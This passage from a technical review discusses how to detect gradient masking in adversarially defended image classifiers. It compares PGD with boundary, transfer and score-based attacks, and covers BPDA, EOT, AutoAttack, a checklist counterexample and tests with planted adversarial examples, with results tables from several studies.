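The attack probably transferred less well because it was targeted, since targeted perturbations usually transfer worse than untargeted ones, and because it did not use momentum, random resizing or several substitutes. Another likely limit was that the ResNet was trained on ordinary images and the retinal model on warped ones. A second, separately trained retinal model would have been a closer substitute. The result shows that PGD on the target works better than a basic transfer attack from a poorly matched model, as it usually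 does when the target is adversarially trained.

### A panda, a shark and the boundary attack

The first boundary attack test used a single photograph of a panda. The attack started from a photograph of a shark and moved towards the panda for 1,000 steps, while keeping the image classified as a shark. PGD had five steps to make the model classify the panda as a shark. The table lists the distance between each attack's final image and the original panda. The last column converts this distance to a typical change per pixel value, assuming the distance is a mean squared difference.

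| Model | Attack | Reported distance | Typical change, in intensity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical fixations | PGD | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.7 |
| Cortical fixations | Boundary | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 12.8 |
| Retinal fixations | PGD | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 |
| Retinal fixations | Boundary | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 9.5 |
| Coarse fixations | Boundary | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.5 |
| Ordinary ResNet | Boundary | 6.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 |

Vuyyuru and colleagues do not give a unit for the distance. It is very unlikely to be the ℓ∞ norm, because 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ would then be less than a hundredth of the 0.001 budget at which PGD hardly affected the cortical model. If the distance is a mean squared difference, which Brendel and colleagues used for the boundary attack, the PGD values correspond to changes of 0.7 and 0.8 levels. These changes are consistent with the PGD results at budgets around 0.005.

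The conversion also makes the gap between the attacks much smaller. The boundary attack's reported distance on the cortical model is about 300 times PGD's, but its perturbation is only about 17 times as long. On the retinal model, the ratio falls from 140 to about 12.

The ordinary ResNet serves as a control because it has no transformation that could hide its gradient. The boundary attack still ended with a typical change of 6.5 levels on it. When Brendel and colleagues ran their targeted attack to convergence on VGG-19, another undefended network, the typical change was about 0.8 levels. The images and networks are different, but an eightfold gap suggests that 1,000 steps were far too few even for an undefended network, and the attack usually needs hundreds of thousands of queries. Vuyyuru and colleagues did not report PGD's distance on the ordinary ResNet, so their results don't show whether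 the gap between PGD and the boundary attack was different on the vision-inspired models.

They also report that the models gave the wrong class a probability of nearly 100% after PGD and about 50% after the boundary attack. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since only PGD is designed to raise that probability. The boundary attack searches for an image right next to the decision boundary, where the two leading classes are almost tied, so it should produce a probability near 50%.

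One reviewer objected that a single image and 1,000 steps could not rule out masked gradients, and noted that the boundary attack was still improving after 10,000 steps in the paper that introduced it. The published version therefore adds a test on ten images, with 10,000 steps of the boundary attack and 20 steps of PGD. PGD found the smaller perturbation for all ten images on both models.

This longer test measured perturbations by the ℓ∞ norm, which puts the boundary attack at a disadvantage because it minimises Euclidean distance instead. For example, changing one pixel value by 0.05 rather than 100 pixel values by 0.01 each halves the Euclidean distance but makes the ℓ∞ norm five times as large.

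The new results satisfied the same reviewer, who was still surprised that the boundary attack had not caught up with PGD, since "with enough steps, it should be at least as good". The choice of norm and the limit of 10,000 steps may be enough to explain this.

### BPDA with the identity as a stand-in

For BPDA, Vuyyuru and colleagues approximated part of the image transformation with the identity function. They tried this on two images, the panda and a frog. The table lists each run's number of steps and whether it found an adversarial example.

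| Image and model | Budget | PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, cortical | 0.005 | 5 steps, found | 60 steps, not found |
| Panda, retinal | 0.005 | 5 steps, found | 120 steps, not found |
| Frog, cortical | 0.01 | 5 steps, found | 300 steps, not found |
| Frog, retinal | 0.005 | 10 steps, found | 300 steps, not found |

BPDA succeeded in all four cases at a budget of 0.5, but that budget is large enough to turn the image into almost anything. Vuyyuru and colleagues report no BPDA runs at budgets between 0.01 and 0.5, so it is unclear whether BPDA needed a slightly larger budget than PGD or a much larger one.

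The identity approximates the retinal model poorly because resampling moves parts of the image, much like the one-pixel shift in the section on BPDA but over longer distances. Suppose resampling moves a detail from 20 pixels right of the fixation point to 50 pixels right. If brightening that detail would raise the loss, an attack that uses the exact gradient brightens the pixel at 20, where the detail is in the original photograph. BPDA brightens the pixel at 50, which shows something else in the original.

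Using five fixation points makes BPDA's error worse, because the resampling moves the same detail to a different place for each point. The exact gradient brings all five slopes back to the right pixel and averages them, whereas BPDA averages slopes from five different parts of the photograph. Taking 300 steps instead of five cannot correct this, because the slopes are in the wrong places at every step.

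For the cortical model, the team replaced only one of three operations, apparently the blur, with the identity and kept the exact derivatives of cropping and subsampling. This approximation does not move anything, but it ignores pixels that affect the result through the blur. Shrinking a square from 240 to 40 pixels across keeps one pixel in 36. With the blur, all the surrounding pixels influence the one that remains, so an attack using the exact gradient changes all of them. Without the blur on the backward pass, the other 35 have a slope of zero for that square, and BPDA changes them only if another square gives them a slope. The real blur then averages the altered pixel with its mostly unaltered neighbours, which removes much of the change.

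There was also little reason to expect BPDA to help, because resampling and blurring both have ordinary derivatives, which PGD was already using. If the ResNet had masked the gradients instead, for example through saturated outputs, BPDA would have used the same masked gradients as PGD. BPDA could therefore have failed on these two images whether or not the models masked their gradients.

### Later tests of foveated networks

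Despite these weaknesses, the reviewers agreed to accept the paper. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) cites the paper's scientific method and its value to computational neuroscience, and lists a more thorough evaluation among the reviewers' suggestions.

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, tested retinal sampling again with a stronger white-box attack. Their version, R-Warp, also averages over five fixation points, but a model that predicts where people would look chooses the points for each image. The attack was 25 steps of Auto-PGD, with budgets from 0.002 to 0.008 in ℓ∞ and from 0.5 to 2 in ℓ2. They found that more steps lowered accuracy only slightly.

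They compared R-Warp with five other models:

- an ordinary ResNet;
- RandAffine, a ResNet whose scores they averaged over five slightly rotated, shifted and slanted copies of the image;
- VOneBlock, a fixed first stage that simulates the primary visual cortex, from Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*;
- R-Blur, their own method, which adds noise to the image and then makes it blurrier and less colourful with distance from the fixation point;
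- an adversarially trained ResNet.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and average accuracy under Auto-PGD. Ecoset is a collection of photographs in 565 classes of everyday objects.

| Model | Ecoset, no attack | Ecoset, Auto-PGD | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 71.2% | 0.8% | 70.3% | 0.1% |
| RandAffine | 67.6% | 3.6% | 68.3% | 2.0% |
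| R-Warp | 71.1% | 4.5% | 67.7% | 2.2% |
| VOneBlock | 72.0% | 16.1% | 68.7% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 63.3% | 23.8% | 60.5% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.1% | 47.5% | 61.3% | 43.5% |

R-Warp was barely more robust than RandAffine, so most of its small advantage over the ordinary ResNet may come from averaging over five altered copies. But on ImageNet10, the coarse fixations model also averaged five views and did no better than the ordinary ResNet at a budget of 0.005. The studies made the five views differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

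R-Warp's accuracy was probably lower than that of the 2020 models more because its task was harder than because the attack was stronger. Shah and Raj used far more classes, which makes it easier for a small change to move an image into the wrong class, and their averages include budgets above 0.005. PGD's results on the 2020 models also barely changed between 20 and 1,000 steps. R-Warp's low accuracy therefore does not mean that the 2020 models had masked gradients, but it suggests that the benefit of retinal sampling on ten very different classes is a poor guide to its benefit on hundreds.

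Shah and Raj also tested R-Blur, but not R-Warp, with a check that does not depend on finding a good attack. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a statistical test to calculate, with at least 99.9% confidence, a distance within which the most common label could not change. At ℓ2 distances of about 0.5 and 1, the share of images with a guaranteed correct label was close to R-Blur's accuracy under Auto-PGD. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies and not to a single run of the network, but the agreement makes it less likely that Auto-PGD had missed many adversarial examples.

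No later study appears to have attacked the 2020 models with a boundary attack run to convergence, the Square Attack or a well-matched substitute model. The most similar defence to have been thoroughly tested is *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the multi-resolution defence from the previous section. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked it, warn that arguments based on human vision are not reliable evidence of robustness. However, the retinal and cortical models use fixed fixation points and a plain average of scores, so they lack the randomness and the CrossMax rule that masked that defence's gradients.

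## What a win for PGD does and does not prove

Vuyyuru and colleagues concluded that their retina-inspired networks do not mask gradients because PGD beat the other attacks. Many papers on defences argue the same way. The argument has three parts:

1. An attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack.
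2. If a black-box attack beats PGD, then PGD was not the best attack available.
3. If PGD beats the black-box attacks, the gradients are not masked.

The first two statements are true, but the third doesn't follow from them. It rests on a comparison of two particular attacks, and both may be far weaker than the strongest attack.

### Why the argument works in only one direction

Carlini and colleagues describe white-box attacks as a superset of black-box ones. An attacker who can choose either attack for each image does at least as well as the better of the two, so

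accuracy under the best attack ≤ min(accuracy under PGD, accuracy under the black-box attack).

Suppose a model keeps 50% accuracy under PGD and 30% under a black-box attack. Its accuracy under the best possible attack is at most 30%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 20% of the images. If the black-box attack leaves 80% accuracy instead, the upper limit is still the 50% from PGD, and accuracy under the best possible attack could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

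Carlini and colleagues draw conclusions from the comparison only when the gradient-free attack wins, which is the valid way to use it. They treat such a win as strong evidence of masking and a sign that the gradient-based attack could be improved. A black-box win still isn't proof of masking, because PGD can also fail when its step size is bad or its loss function is unsuitable.

Other papers reverse the argument. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists a win for gradient-based attacks among the properties that indicate unmasked gradients. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) tested a defence on adversarial examples from substitute networks of the same architecture, and treats high accuracy on them as a sign that the defence does not mask gradients. The defence's accuracy on PGD examples was 91.5% when the substitute had ordinary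 training and 83.5% when it had adversarial training. By that reasoning, a worse substitute gives stronger evidence against masking, although the defence's gradients are the same in both tests.

A win for PGD is still some evidence against gradient masking if the black-box attack was likely to expose it. Suppose half of all new defences mask their gradients, and a black-box attack beats PGD on 80% of those and 5% of the others. If PGD wins, the probability of masking falls from 50% to about 17%. If the black-box attack instead beats PGD on only 10% of the masked defences, a PGD win lowers the probability only to about 49%.

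### What the comparison takes for granted

The black-box attack has to be strong, well tuned and run for long enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only labels, and they note that black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. They suggest plotting an attack's success against the number of iterations to check that it has levelled off. They credit SPSA with breaking many defences but warn that its many settings can be hard to tune.

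For transfer attacks, Carlini and colleagues advise using a substitute as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an existing network, they suggest attacking that network without the added layers. They also recommend trying an adversarially trained substitute, attacking several substitutes together, and making examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

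PGD can succeed on more images than a black-box attack and still miss some on which the black-box attack succeeds. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, PGD fools it on 60 of them, and a black-box attack fools it on 40. If those 40 are all among the 60, the black-box attack found nothing new. If 25 of them are not, PGD missed at least 25 vulnerable images, and the model's accuracy under attack is at most 15% instead of 40%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise checking whether the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded have something in common, and finding out why the white-box attack failed on them.

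The defence must also not disable the black-box attack. Suppose a change to the image raises the loss by 0.01, but random noise inside the model shifts the loss by about 0.1 on every query. A score-based attack that compares the two losses once will correctly judge whether the change raised the loss only about 53% of the time. The same noise may weaken PGD less, because each backward pass gives a noisy slope for every pixel instead of a single noisy number. PGD can therefore win even though the noise has weakened both attacks.

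According to Carlini and colleagues, when a gradient-free attack fails, the model is most often randomised. They recommend averaging over the randomness and attacking the model with the randomness fixed. If the attack still fails with fixed randomness, it probably contains a mistake. Once it works, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and check that the success rate falls.

Two attacks can also fail for the same reason. PGD and SPSA often maximise the same cross-entropy loss. If a model's outputs are so saturated that this loss is exactly zero for every nearby image, both the gradient and SPSA's finite differences are zero. Carlini and colleagues ask for substantially different attacks and a loss that suits the defence.

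They present all this advice as a list of common mistakes and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, and they point out that some of the strongest known defences, including adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy them all.

### A noisy defence that passed the checks

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample. They start from five signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed:

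- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not always succeed;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples;
- a larger budget does not increase the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of five signs of gradient masking might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that nevertheless take the absence of all five to show that a defence does not depend on masking.

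Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defence from 2019. It adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers, and training adjusts the strength of the noise. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with this defence on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned a vision transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000. Both networks were also trained adversarially. They attacked each network with ten steps of PGD from five random starts, first with one noisy gradient per step and then with EOT, using 25 draws of the noise for the ResNet and 5 for DeiT-S. The table gives robust accuracies for one version of the defence.

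| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The noise seems to make every network more robust when the attack is ordinary PGD, but it makes every network less robust when the attack uses EOT. This reversal occurred in all 16 tested combinations of network, budget and type of noise.

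The masking was only partial. At 4/255, ordinary PGD overestimated the ResNet's accuracy by at least 16 percentage points, but the network kept 44.50% accuracy because of its adversarial training. PGD still beat FGSM, so the first of the five signs was absent. For the other signs, Popovic and colleagues rely on the defence's original paper and did not repeat the tests on their own networks. Their results therefore show that a defence reported to pass the checks can mask gradients, but not that these networks would pass all five. They recommend adding EOT to the list, but warn that it would still miss some cases.

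### How often PGD wins

Dong and colleagues compared 15 attacks on 16 models, two of which had no defence. They used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start, and left out PGD because the two usually give similar results. They added BPDA or EOT to the white-box attacks where a defence required it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The transfer column shows accuracy under the most damaging of four transfer attacks. SPSA and NATTACK, another score-based attack, used up to 20,000 queries. NATTACK learns a distribution of perturbations from which a random draw is likely to fool the model.

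| Model | BIM | Best transfer | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 48.3% | 70.0% | 61.1% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 56.8% | 70.5% | 64.9% | 55.8% |
| DeepDefense, a regularised network | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Convex, training with a provable guarantee | 34.3% | 55.3% | 39.7% | 33.1% |
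| JPEG compression | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5% | 59.8% | 78.7% | 48.6% |
| ADP, an ensemble of varied networks | 12.2% | 70.4% | 9.7% | 2.4% |

BIM beat the transfer attacks on all eight models, by at least 13 percentage points, but this was a very easy test to pass. Transfer attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 92.6% on unaltered images to 70.3%, and left the adversarially trained network with 70.0%. BIM would still have won on the undefended network if it had fooled only a quarter as many images. The substitute for most targets was the TRADES model, which was a poor match for an ordinary network. Dong and colleagues chose it because examples from less robust models rarely transferred to the robust ones.

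The score-based attack NATTACK, by contrast, beat BIM on four models, tied on two and lost on two. On TRADES and Convex, BIM beat SPSA, another score-based attack, but lost to NATTACK by about one point, so whether these models passed would depend on which black-box attack was used. A one-point gap is weak evidence of masking, since BIM might have closed it with a few more steps or another loss. The ten-point gap on ADP is stronger evidence.

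The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. SPSA lowered its accuracy only from 86.1% to 78.7%, while BIM lowered it to 23.5%. A much weaker gradient attack that left accuracy at 60% would also have beaten SPSA comfortably. Dong and colleagues say query attacks fail on such models because the random predictions make the estimated gradients and search directions unreliable.

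AutoAttack allows a comparison on more models. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a targeted attack using their rescaled margin loss. The third is FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth is the Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models without randomness, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 models.

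The main results cover 46 of these models, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the Square Attack on 30 of them. It won on 21 of the 28 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget and on none of the nine MNIST models. The following results are all for CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
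| Kim and Wang (2020) | 56.64% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), first model | 59.09% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), second model | 69.62% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The two models from Wang and Zhang come from the same paper and have almost the same accuracy without an attack. Auto-PGD beat the Square Attack on the first model and lost to it on the second, so only the second would have raised suspicion. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy overestimated the accuracy under attack of both models, by at least 29 and 42 points. The model from Kim and Wang would also have raised no suspicion, despite an overestimate of at least 22 points.

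These failures were a minority. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and the full AutoAttack differed by more than 10 points on nine of the 28 CIFAR-10 models. The Square Attack beat Auto-PGD on seven of those nine and on none of the other 19. A win over the Square Attack was therefore a useful sign for these models, since only two of Auto-PGD's 21 wins came with a gap that large. A win over a poorly matched transfer attack would be much less useful. The count of two could also be too low, because AutoAttack itself can miss adversarial examples. It left the k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues reduced a similar network to almost zero.

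The Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on the k-winners-take-all network and on eight of the nine MNIST models, and it tied for strongest on the ninth. On every other model, the targeted version of Auto-PGD beat it. So for most of the CIFAR-10 models on which cross-entropy Auto-PGD lost to the Square Attack, a different gradient attack won, as a white-box attack is expected to. The gradients of the class scores still contained useful information that the cross-entropy attack did not use well.

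The black-box attack was again weak against randomised models. On an ensemble of five noisy ResNets, the Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 82.39% to 78.61%, even after Croce and Hein changed it to average 20 predictions for each decision. Auto-PGD with averaged gradients lowered accuracy to 48.81%.

### Three papers from 2026

Researchers still compare white-box and black-box attacks to rule out gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an adversarially trained network a small module that rescales one layer's outputs. The paper reports that PGD gets stronger with more steps and with a larger budget, and that the Square Attack is the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks. It presents these results as evidence against masking.

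Their other results show why the last check is not enough. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 47.51% to 57.01%, but under AutoAttack only from 44.28% to 47.28%. Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained network with the module switched off. Accuracy with the module on was 8.1 points higher under PGD but only 0.6 points higher under AutoAttack. Training with the module seems to have made the network slightly more robust, while the active module mostly made PGD less effective. The Square Attack could be the weakest of the four attacks whether or not the module was weakening PGD in this way.

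Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, study models that classify an image by its similarity to training images. They check for masking by comparing white-box attacks with SPSA, focusing on a faster approximation that passes each image through a large set of random weights. With weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, SPSA always leaves higher accuracy than PGD, and they conclude that there is no masking. With weights chosen for the Laplacian kernel, a different measure of similarity, SPSA leaves much lower accuracy than the white-box attacks, so the white-box accuracy figures are too high.

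The finding about the Laplacian models is sound, because SPSA found adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the random weights, which follow a Cauchy distribution and are sometimes extremely large. Large weights make the output oscillate rapidly as the image changes, like the sine term in the earlier one-pixel example, and SPSA smooths out these oscillations. Gaussian weights can also be large, but PGD recovers from the resulting bad gradients over several steps.

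The conclusion about the Gaussian models is less secure. All the attacks on images maximised cross-entropy, so a problem with that loss could weaken both the white-box attacks and SPSA. This matters because some of the results are surprising. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, one Gaussian kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy at 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks might overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth losses. An attack that uses a margin loss or only the predicted labels would directly test whether the robustness is overestimated.

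Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked object detectors built from spiking neurons. On one of them, EMS-YOLO, ten steps of PGD at 8/255 removed only 29% of the detections but reduced mean average precision from 0.528 to 0.042. Auto-PGD, a stronger optimiser, run for 100 steps at the same limit, removed 89% of the detections but left a slightly higher precision of 0.056. Kang and Baek note that this resembles gradient masking, but they argue that the gradients are informative, partly because transfer attacks had no effect.

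A failed transfer attack is poor evidence for that, since the substitute may just have been unlike the detector. Their observation that PGD removes more detections with more steps is more convincing. The attack's loss is the sum of the detector's confidence scores, so it is designed to remove detections, and Auto-PGD was much better at this than PGD. The small difference in accuracy between the two attacks therefore doesn't show masking either. However, attacks on spiking networks depend on the choice of stand-in, so trying several would be a better check than a transfer attack.

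### Better tests

One alternative is to measure how much masking there is. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that checklists mostly give yes-or-no answers and reveal little about the shape of the loss. It proposes several metrics that take little compute and could indicate masking the way validation accuracy indicates overfitting, and tests them on defences with different degrees of masking. A graded measure would suit parametric noise injection, where the gradients were misleading but still partly useful.

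Another approach is to test an attack on a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they

1. draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly on its edge;
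2. pass all the points through every layer of the model except the last;
3. train a new last layer to put the inner points, including the original image, in one class and the edge points in another;
4. run the original attack on the modified model.

If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for the original image. If it can't, the test skips that image. The new layer's scores cover a similar range to the old one's, so that any problem caused by very large or small scores remains. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images.

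Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. For Sarkar and colleagues' defence, the original attack found adversarial examples for only 4% of the modified models. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed with a perfect score. The corrected attack also reduced the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

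The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because the modified model always labels the original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy because random guessing found an adversarial example more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a random attack with about the same number of queries and compare the success rates. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the random attack then does nearly as well, the result is meaningless.

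An attack that fails the test can still defeat a defence. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences scored below 95%, which suggests that stronger attacks exist. The test also has to be adapted for models whose last layer is not a simple weighted sum. A defence that masks gradients in an unusual final step could pass if the evaluator replaced that step with an ordinary layer.

The test works for any kind of attack, so an evaluator could also run it on the black-box attacks being compared with PGD. If the boundary attack or a transfer attack can't find the planted examples, PGD's win over that attack is not evidence that the gradients are sound.

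For a few models, a proof can put an upper limit on the number of images for which any attack has missed adversarial examples. The most robust MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested is proven to have an accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.32% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 93.97% under the Square Attack and 93.96% under AutoAttack. The Square Attack, which is black-box, beat Auto-PGD, but Auto-PGD had missed adversarial examples for at most 2% of the images. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where both are possible, but note that a proof covers only the images tested and often takes too much computation even for modestly sized networks.
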